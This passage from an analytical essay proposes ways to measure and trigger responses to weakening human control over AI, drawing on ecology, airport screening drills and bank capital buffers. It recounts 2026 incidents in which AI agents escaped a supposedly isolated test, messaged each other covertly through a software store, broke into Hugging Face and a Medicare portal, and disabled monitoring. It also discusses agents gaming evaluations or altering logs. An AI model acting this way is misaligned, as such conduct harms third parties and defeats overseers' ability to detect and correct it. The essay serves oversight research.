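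These studies are weak evidence about human control over AI even if their results are right. The upheavals followed decades of slow change, in societies where people still did all the work. If Scheffer and colleagues are right about the cause, people abandoned an order that no longer served them, which is closer to exercising control over their institutions than to losing it.

Global Tipping Points (2023) is cautious about using the signals in societies at all. Societies don't always have a bifurcation to approach, and their indicators can rise for ordinary reasons. Autocorrelation in social media messages, for example, may rise because a holiday is coming. Interviews and surveys are expensive, so researchers seldom repeat them often enough to detect a trend. Global Tipping Points also says that false alarms, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 predictions of famine, have made the public less willing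 to believe later warnings.

The organisation's 2025 report is more hopeful about deliberate change. It says that "early opportunity signals" can show when an established system, such as one based on fossil fuels, is losing resilience and may be easier to replace. But the same reasoning applies to human control, which could also lose resilience and become easier to replace.

It is also hard to tell when a social transition has happened. Global Tipping Points gives the example of a fishing village whose people take up other work and eventually stop thinking of themselves as a fishing community. Researchers can measure a collapse in fish stocks, but they are unlikely to have regular data on how the villagers see themselves, so they couldn't say exactly when that changed. If an organisation gradually hands its decisions to AI, there may also be no clear date when it lost control, and without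 one, researchers can't check whether a warning signal came early enough.

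## What could be measured in AI-run systems

An organisation that has handed its decisions to AI can record the times of events such as an agent making a mistake, somebody noticing it and the correction taking effect. If human control is weakening, the intervals between these events should get longer. The organisation can measure these intervals even if it can never say when it lost control.

Such dates can serve as an early-warning signal only if the variable depends on human control itself, not on something that tends to accompany it. Somebody also has to measure the variable often, and in the same way throughout. The organisation needs readings from a period when control was healthy, just as van Beers and colleagues needed flights without damage to recognise the effect of a damaged propeller. It also needs many small disturbances, because without them there are no recoveries to time.

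### Why AI adoption is a poor measure

The easiest thing to count is how much of the work AI does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that such counts don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who write all their code with AI may have lost nothing important, and many people would call the change an improvement.

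Data in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) support this objection. The study classified real conversations with AI by subject and by their potential to disempower the user. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations but carried minimal risk. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of disempowerment potential, about 8%, and the high-risk subjects together made up a smaller share of conversations than software development. Ranking the subjects by usage would therefore not have identified the riskiest ones. But the study is about individual users, and a firm can lose the ability to maintain its own software even if none of its programmers' conversations looks harmful.

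Adoption is more like the nutrient load entering a lake than the condition of the water. Measuring it gives some idea of how strong the pressure on the system is, but not of how quickly the system recovers.

The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, and asking whether people can still predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with somebody who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. An employer could test this by having managers forecast the agents' decisions on fifty cases before seeing the decisions. Forecasts that got worse every year would be a bad sign. Good forecasts would offer only limited reassurance, since people can predict a decision without being able to change it.

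### Errors, queues and reversals

For every error its AI agents make, the hypothetical insurer could record when the agent made it, when a person noticed it, when someone corrected the process, and when the same error last came back. The insurer needs the last date because a correction that doesn't hold isn't a recovery. If people remove a constant share k of the outstanding errors each day, an error lasts 1/k days on average. A rise in that average from 5 days to 10 would mean that k had fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, which would be a direct measurement of slowing recovery.

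But the record contains only errors that somebody has found. Suppose errors stay hidden for 60 days on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. People would have found only about a fifth of the errors made in the last 30 days, after an average of about 9 days. The most recent figures would therefore show fewer errors and faster discovery even if nothing had improved. The insurer could wait a year before judging each month's errors, but that would delay any warning by a year.

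The backlog of cases awaiting human review is easier to measure every day. Suppose the insurer's reviewers can check 100 claims a day and a storm brings 200 extra ones. The time they need to clear the extra claims is

clearing time = extra claims / (daily capacity − ordinary daily arrivals)

With 80 ordinary arrivals a day, the reviewers need 10 days to clear the backlog. With 95 they need 40, and with 99 they need 200. This slowing appears while the reviewers are still keeping up on ordinary days, so it could give warning that they are running out of capacity. But a manager can also empty the queue by letting reviewers approve claims they haven't read, or by having the agents refer fewer claims to people, and either would make the backlog look better while weakening human control.

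The rate at which people override AI decisions is just as ambiguous, because it falls both when the agents improve and when the reviewers stop paying attention. How it changes after a disturbance is more informative. If a software update makes the agents worse, overrides should jump and then fall back as people get the fault fixed. If overrides took longer to return to normal after each faulty update, that would be a sign of slowing. No jump at all would be worse, since it would mean nobody had noticed the fault.

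The insurer could also measure how long its systems take to stop following a rule that management has withdrawn. Staff would count the share of decisions that still follow the rule each day. In a healthy firm, that share might halve every day. As control weakens, it might halve every week, or stop falling because some agents keep copying the old rule from earlier cases. Of these measures, this one is closest to human control as defined at the start, because it covers whether people can make a change last. But firms don't reverse policies often, and some policies are much harder to reverse than others. The insurer might get around this by testing a harmless change, such as rewording a standard letter every month.

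### Errors planted on purpose

If the insurer plants some errors itself, it knows how many of those there were to find. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it.

Planted errors would help estimate how many real errors the tired reviewers described earlier are missing. Those reviewers kept correcting 80 errors a week while the number they missed rose from 20 to 80. If they catch half of the planted errors, the agents are probably making about 160 real errors a week (80 / 0.5). With 200 planted errors a week, uncertainty in the catch rate would give a range of about 140 to 186 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

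Even quite small changes in performance show up in the airport data. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which officers' performance began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. The share of prohibited items they detected fell by 2%, then fell faster as the shift went on. Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching something on which very little happens is probably too long for demanding work.

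Detecting a change that small takes many trials. To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 78% with reasonable confidence, the insurer would need about 3,300 planted errors in each period it compares. A fall from 80% to 70% would require only about 150. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, therefore recommend aggregating the results before judging an officer. They also recommend using a large library of representative items and adjusting for the difficulty of each image, which depends on the angle of the item, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is. Without a similar adjustment, an insurer that planted harder errors than it had the year before could conclude that its reviewers had got worse when they hadn't.

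Planted images can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested officers on images from an international airport because some of the images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes would score well on them and might still miss real errors. People also overlook more targets when targets are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* cites a 2007 paper that calls low prevalence a "stubborn source of errors". Planting errors makes them less rare, so even if the fakes are convincing, reviewers probably do better during the test than they would without it. That is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the insurer has to plant them at a steady rate to compare one year with another.

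AI reviewers may have their own ways of recognising a test. OpenAI's report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that reasoned at length about how an evaluation would grade them. Agents doing the insurer's checking might treat a suspected test differently from ordinary work.

A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the more basic objection that planted errors reveal whether reviewers notice the kinds of failure the tester expected, but oversight also fails when people notice a problem and respond slowly, or don't respond at all because they fear liability. The test would therefore have to continue after detection. The insurer might plant a fault that someone can fix only by switching off an agent, and measure the time until the fault is permanently fixed. It would need to keep the fault away from real customers, which limits how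 realistic the drill can be.

Drills also help with the shortage of data. Van Beers and colleagues cite work showing that people can measure slowing down in short, separate bursts rather than continuously. An insurer could run one intensive week of drills every quarter. If correction times vary about as much as they would with a constant daily chance of correction, 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the average to within about 10%, and so to distinguish an average of 5 days from one of 7.

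### The series that exist in 2026

Incident databases offer ready-made data, but even a perfect count of incidents would measure only how often things go wrong. Those incidents correspond to the shocks in the equations used earlier, whereas early-warning signals concern how quickly a system recovers from shocks. The counts are also hard to interpret. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), reports OpenAI's finding that flawed training data can give a model harmful "personas", and its methods for correcting them. An AI wrote the entry's summary. A count that includes such entries could rise because of more accidents, more research, more news coverage or a change in the monitor's software.

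The same is true of two records that OpenAI reconstructed after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated with one another without permission. These records are closer to a proper time series than anything else described here, because OpenAI applied its monitoring to successive stages of a single run. They show a growing disturbance, but not whether the people in charge were responding more slowly.

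Studies of conversations could produce a time series if somebody applied the same classification to new conversations every month. Analysts would still have to separate changes in what people use AI for from changes in how it affects them. Suppose 8% of conversations about relationships have disempowering potential and 1% of all others do. If conversations about relationships grow from 5% of the total to 10%, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7%, even though neither kind has become riskier. *Who's in Charge?* avoids this problem by giving a separate rate for each subject.

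The indices laboratories publish of how much of their own research AI carries out are adoption figures, so they are open to the same objection. They would be more useful alongside a record of how often researchers rejected the AI's work and how long they took to find its mistakes.

OpenAI started the closest thing to a public record of detection on 16 September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has no deadline for complex ones. The record will therefore contain the quick cases first, and the slow ones, which matter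 most for studying delays, will arrive later or not at all.

Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* notes OpenAI's warning that the reports describe single instances and aren't evidence of how often misalignment occurs. The criteria are also likely to change, since the company plans to work out more objective ones with other developers, researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. New criteria would improve the reports but make them no longer comparable with earlier ones, a problem that also arises in satellite records when a sensor is replaced.

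Many of the detectors are AI systems too. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that search old conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened, then look for anything the model did to cause it. Such a search can find errors that no person noticed. But replacing the judge with a better one would change the number of errors found and how old they appear to be, even if people's ability to notice errors stayed the same.

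### What the incidents of 2026 can show

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have unusually detailed public timelines. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. Its dates, given below, are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June.

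| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Email to the agency's staff seeing it | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Seeing the email to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

Discovery took up to 54 of the roughly 88 days. OpenAI then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. Planted errors alone would not measure this kind of delay in responding to a recognised failure. The email then went to a public inbox, which staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The article also says the case was not among the six reports published on 16 September because cases that affect an outside party go on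 the "Slow Track".

The second incident shows how much a measured delay depends on its starting point. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal software store, and reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI, except for 25 May, which Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives as the day OpenAI discovered the messages.

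| Counting from | Counting to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | OpenAI discovers such messages, 25 May | 13 days |
| First message between agents, 12 May | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 54 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, 19 July | 11 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |

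A team had seen the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July security incident did not know what the messages meant. They responded to an outage caused by the agents' activity and rebuilt Artifactory by 8 July. In an error log, this would count as a recovery in three days. But the agents were back on the internet the same day, so the system had not recovered by the stricter definition, which requires the correction to last.

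The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports still earlier activity. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and were probing the site by 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. One expert who reviewed the evidence called the hacking a "clear warning sign". It was a warning in the ordinary sense, because somebody could have recognised it as an early stage of the same trouble. An early-warning signal of the kind ecologists compute would be a trend across many small incidents, most of which lead to nothing.

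One could look for such a trend in the published delays. The oldest case seems to be an upload that The Indian Express dates to October 2025 and Financial Express lists as discovered about seven months later, on 25 May 2026. OpenAI detected the two most recent cases, from 3 and 6 October 2026, on the days they occurred, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Six of the delays, ordered by when the events began, are about 7 months, 13 days, 54 days, 9 days, 0 days and 0 days. Kendall's tau for this list is −0.8, so OpenAI would seem to be recovering much faster than before.

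Most of that trend could come from how the cases got onto the list. A case from early October 2026 that OpenAI published on 20 October cannot have taken seven months to find, and any errors from that week that are still undiscovered can't be on the list yet. Three of the six cases published in September have the same discovery date, 25 May, which suggests their delays depend on when somebody looked for them.

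OpenAI also found the cases in different ways. It found the Medicare break-in by reviewing old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The investigation that led to Hugging Face began with an alert about unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own systems, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring for this behaviour, so this is not an independent test of the monitor.

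Better monitoring improves control, so some of the fall in delays may be real. But the better monitoring is a one-off change in equipment, and it doesn't show whether people are becoming slower or faster at dealing with what the monitor finds. The disturbances also differed greatly in size. One was a single uploaded file and the other was an attack by hundreds of agents, so their recovery times aren't directly comparable.

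Six cases would be too few even if they were all comparable. Under the assumption used for the insurer's drills, six delays would give the average delay only to within about 40%. Detections since OpenAI extended its monitoring are better treated as the start of a new series. Telling whether recovery is slowing will require many more detections, and some planted errors to show what the monitor misses.

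## A trigger that acts before the point of no return

An organisation that found its correction times lengthening would still have to decide how to respond. It can make that decision in advance by setting a trigger, which ties an observed value to a required action. The action helps only if it takes effect before the point of no return.

### How early a warning has to come

A warning comes early enough if

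start of the signal + time to detect it + time to decide + time the remedy takes < last date on which a working remedy still helps

The point of no return already allows for the time the remedy takes, so people have to detect the signal and reach a decision before then.

Suppose the insurer's correction times start to lengthen in January. It runs drills every quarter and waits for two bad results, which takes about six months. The board needs another three months to agree, and recruiting and training claims handlers takes twelve, so the remedy takes effect after 21 months. If the remaining staff can keep the process running for only 20, the warning was accurate but came too late. Monthly drills might cut detection to three months and the total to 18. Keeping a trained reserve that could take over within two months would help more, cutting the total to 11 months even with quarterly drills.

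Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether early-warning signals could meet this kind of deadline. In their model of a lake fishery, large fish eat small fish, and small fish eat the young of the large ones, so either kind can dominate. Anglers can tip the lake towards the small fish by catching too many large ones, and people who build along the shore can do the same by clearing away the fallen trees where young fish hide.

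The two causes, fishing and shoreline development, differ in how quickly people can undo them. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch could still prevent a permanent change in the lake ten years into the shift, but restoring the shoreline had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started. The indicators rose strongly only once the shift was under way. Managers who acted at once could therefore still prevent a permanent change caused by fishing, but the warning came decades too late to prevent one caused by development.

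The figures of 10 and 45 years come from one model and wouldn't apply to another lake, let alone to an insurer, but the dependence on how fast people can change the driver should still hold. The researchers who stopped a bloom in Michigan only had to stop adding nutrients. An insurer can likewise revoke an agent's permissions within minutes, but rebuilding a claims department takes years. There is also little point in switching off the agents if nobody is left to handle the claims.

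Biggs and colleagues wanted researchers to define critical levels of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of looking for a change in it. They also wanted policy processes that respond faster. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) quotes Biggs as saying that there is often "a discrete window for policy action".

A better indicator can leave more time to act before the point of no return. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, tested six indicators on a model of a lake filling with nutrients. One based on the fast fluctuations in the record gave the best advance warning, even with incomplete information about what was driving the change in the lake.

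The window for acting may also close more gradually than Biggs suggests. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) simulates a lake and the people around it. In the simulation, a regime shift was more like a slippery slope, which people could manage and even reverse, though slow policy strongly affected how long restoration took. Acting late to restore a lake can therefore still be worthwhile. Human control is harder to restore, because people need some of it to order the restoration.

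### When an alarm is worth acting on

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 AI-run organisations, 20 of which (2%) are approaching a threshold. A test catches 80% of those and gives a false alarm for 20% of the rest. It raises 16 true alarms and 196 false ones, so about 7.5% of its alarms are true (16 / 212).

The alarm can still be worth acting on. If a collapse would cost $20 million and a remedy always prevents it, acting on an alarm averts an expected loss of $1.5 million, so the remedy is worth using only if it costs less than that. If the remedy works only half the time, the limit falls to $750,000.

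Of the 788 organisations without an alarm, 4 (0.5%) are approaching the threshold. A precaution that costs less than about $100,000 is therefore worth taking at every organisation, with or without an alarm. The alarm changes the decision only for precautions that cost between $100,000 and $1.5 million.

Further tests can justify a more expensive remedy. If each test errs independently of the others, an organisation that fails two has a 25% chance of approaching the threshold, and one that fails three has a 57% chance. At that point the $5 million remedy is worth using. But only 51% of the threatened organisations fail all three tests, and testing takes time that they may not have. An organisation can stop delegating anything further while it repeats the test, so that the driver at least stays where it is. This step is reversible, and if the alarm was false, the organisation has lost only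 a few weeks of expansion.

Correlated errors and repeated testing make the calculation less favourable. Tests often err together, as when unusual weather raises every indicator at once, and then the second test adds little. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. With a 20% chance of a false alarm each month, a healthy organisation would have at least one false alarm in 93% of years, and its managers would soon stop paying attention. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more transitions. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* plots this trade-off.

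The calculation also doesn't help in choosing when to act if the possible loss is very large. Even a 0.5% chance of permanent human disempowerment would justify almost any expense, with or without an alarm, which is an argument for permanent precautions.

### A bank rule tied to credit

Bank supervisors have used a graded trigger, the countercyclical capital buffer, for more than a decade. It requires banks to hold extra capital when lending grows too fast, and lets them use it when trouble comes. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

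The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation. Supervisors divide total credit to households and firms by GDP and subtract the ratio's long-term trend. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap, measured in percentage points. The guide calls for no buffer while the gap is below 2 and for the maximum of 2.5% when it is above 10. In between,

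buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2)

A gap of 6 therefore calls for a buffer of 1.25%. The percentages refer to risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more.

Supervisors announce a buffer increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, so the gap has to open well before a crisis for the buffer to be ready. The Committee chose this measure partly because the credit ratio tended to rise smoothly, well above its trend, before the most serious crises. The measure also includes credit from every source, including bonds and lenders other than banks, so moving loans off banks' books doesn't lower it.

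The trend is the weak point because it is hard to estimate for the latest quarter. The standard method draws a smooth line through the record, but there is no later data yet to show whether a recent rise was a boom or a lasting change. Suppose the ratio is 150% and the trend is estimated at 145%. The gap is 5 percentage points, so the buffer should be 0.94%. If later data put that quarter's trend at 149%, the gap was only 1 point and the buffer should have been zero.

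Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that errors of this kind were common in the United States. Revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself, and most came from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the data. In late 2001 and mid-2003, the figures available at the time would have triggered a buffer that the final figures would not. Edge and Meisenzahl calculated that banks might have cut lending substantially in response, which would have held back an economy recovering from recession.

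However, a gap that is later revised can still be a useful warning. Supervisors need the figure they have at the time to predict crises, and it can do so even if the trend is later re-estimated. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, accepts that many of the criticisms have merit but finds the gap a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

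Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, estimate that European banks would have held about €289 billion of extra capital by 2006 if supervisors had followed the guide. EU governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions after the crisis. This comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 after that crisis, by looking at past crises, and because spare capital in one country doesn't cover losses in another.

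European authorities don't follow the guide. The Committee had told them from the start to use judgement, and Döme and Sigmund found that neither the gap nor the other indicators recommended in Europe explained their decisions. By the time of an ECB (2019) review, the gap was below 2 points in all but two euro area countries, so following the guide strictly would have left most of them with no buffer. When the pandemic hit, a shock unrelated to credit, banks had little extra capital for supervisors to release.

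Many authorities have since adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold in normal times regardless of the gap. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) permits this but doesn't require it. Supervisors who adopt this buffer expect their indicator to miss some crises and accept the cost of a permanent margin to cover them.

### Warning levels for AI

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose warning levels for AI modelled on those for terrorism and pandemics. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning level depends on where and how often people observe these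 behaviours.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such behaviour observed anywhere |
| 1 | Observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

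The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, which is its main purpose. One of its weaknesses as a trigger is that it records what AI systems do but barely measures how well people respond. If one firm fixes incidents within an hour and another takes two months, both get the same rating until corrections stop working altogether, at Level 5. An early-warning signal would have to show the second firm's repair time growing from an hour to two months.

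Some incidents fit several levels. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents broke into another company's systems, which arguably meets the Level 4 criterion of measurable harm. The rating is also hard to lower, because nobody can undo a published research finding. Better monitoring would raise the rating even if the systems hadn't changed.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. They take no position on the current level and leave detailed countermeasures to later publications. Until someone ties each level to an action, the scale only describes risk. No one can yet check whether the levels come in the right order or leave enough time between them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* summary page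 says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist".

### Thresholds, pauses and a withdrawn pledge

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks. These thresholds can take effect before anything has gone wrong. But they measure something closer to the driver than to human control, as figures for AI adoption do, so a model below every threshold could still run a firm whose staff had forgotten how to check it.

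OpenAI has used a capability judgement in this way. On 7 August 2026 it decided that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company then extended its monitoring of training and tests to all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

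The monitoring comes with a rule that is closer to a strict trigger. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitor picking up something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process should take about an hour. The rule's weakness is that it still relies on people to stop valuable work because of a warning they don't understand. It also responds to a violation that may already have begun, so it resembles the trading pause in the Flash Crash more than an early-warning signal.

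The larger pauses of 2026 followed incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* specifies that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller runs so that staff could test the safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

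These pauses show that developers can stop quickly when they want to, but not that they would stop because of a trend, before an incident. In another case, OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods and noticed unwanted behaviour that its standard tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. The limited release worked as a probe, and the pause caused little disruption because so few people had come to depend on the model.

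Anthropic had earlier made a stronger promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it withdrew the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a developer that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. But competition also helps push organisations to delegate too much, so a pledge with this exception lapses under the kind of pressure it was supposed to withstand. Anthropic did pause some training later that year without being bound to, so restraint is still possible without a pledge, but nobody outside the company can count on it.

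### A candidate rule

A rule for human control could combine regular probes, a fixed margin that doesn't depend on the readings, and actions that become stronger as the readings worsen. Selkoe and colleagues (2015), in *Principles for managing marine ecosystems prone to tipping points*, similarly recommend spending more on monitoring and prevention as a dramatic change becomes more likely. The example below is an untested illustration for the hypothetical insurer, and another organisation would need different numbers.

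The insurer plants 100 faults every quarter and measures the average time to repair them permanently. While control was healthy, the average was 5 days. The rule uses fixed levels, as Biggs and colleagues advised, so nobody has to argue about whether a trend is significant.

| Average time to a lasting correction | Required action |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 days | Carry on, and run the next drill in three months |
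| More than 6 days | Delegate nothing further, and repeat the drill at once |
| More than 6 days again | Return the affected decisions to people within a month |
| More than 10 days, or a failed attempt to switch off an agent | Shut down the agents concerned immediately |

The fixed margin applies whatever the drills show. Under it, people handle a set share of claims without AI, enough staff stay trained to take over the urgent ones, and the off switch doesn't depend on the agents. The right share is unknown, and the 40% that people needed in Park and colleagues' simulations would be expensive.

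In the worst case, the insurer waits three months for the next drill, spends about a month on each of two drills and takes a month to return the decisions to people. That makes six months, compared with 21 in the first example. The time is shorter mostly because the insurer has a trained reserve and made the decision in advance.

The insurer also needs a rule for ending the restrictions. If it resumed delegating as soon as the average fell below 6 days, it could end up repeatedly lifting and reimposing them as the average moved above and below that limit. It might instead require two normal drills in a row and an explanation of what had gone wrong.

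### Where the rule could fail

False alarms should be manageable if the drills work as intended. Assuming a constant daily chance of correction, a healthy firm would exceed 6 days by chance in about 3% of drills, while a firm that had slowed to an average of 7 days would exceed 6 days in about 93%. If 20 of 1,000 firms had slowed that much, about 39% of first alarms would be correct, as would about 95% of alarms confirmed by a second drill.

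Real drills would do worse, because both might fall in the holiday season or use harder faults than before. False alarms would also rise, from 3% of drills to about 18%, if the insurer had measured its baseline as 5 days when the healthy average was really 5.5. The insurer would therefore need several drills before it delegated much.

Abrupt failures are a more serious problem, because a quarterly drill can't reveal a failure that happens between drills. The insurer could run an extra drill whenever it installs a new model, before giving that model any authority. It could also copy OpenAI's rule and pause whenever staff can't explain an apparent violation within a fixed time. None of these measures would reveal a concealed takeover of the kind discussed earlier. The insurer's only protections against one would be the fixed margin and any limits it places on its agents, and either could fail.

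Managers will also want to move the limits. After a second bad drill in a profitable year, someone will correctly point out that the 6-day limit is arbitrary. The insurer could publish its limits and baseline and let an outside body veto changes. It could also tighten limits immediately but loosen them only after a year's delay. The Basel buffer works the opposite way because banks are meant to draw on it in a crisis, whereas a crisis is when a firm most needs its limits on AI.

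Because of competition, a rule needs to bind rivals too. Basel is a precedent. A bank's home supervisor applies the capital buffer set by the borrower's country, up to 2.5%, so foreign banks can't undercut local ones by escaping the requirement. An equivalent for AI would require regulators in several countries to accept the same drills and agree on what counts as a lasting correction.

Finally, the insurer may depend on its agents to run the test. If they choose the faults, keep the log or calculate the average, they can distort the result, even unintentionally. People would have to plant the faults and time the corrections using records that the agents can't alter. They could also check the log by adding a few entries and seeing whether those survive. An AI monitor from another supplier might help with the volume, though it could share the agents' blind spots. Running the drill takes staff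 who understand the work. If an insurer has let them go and can't run a drill without its agents, the rule should treat that as a failed drill.
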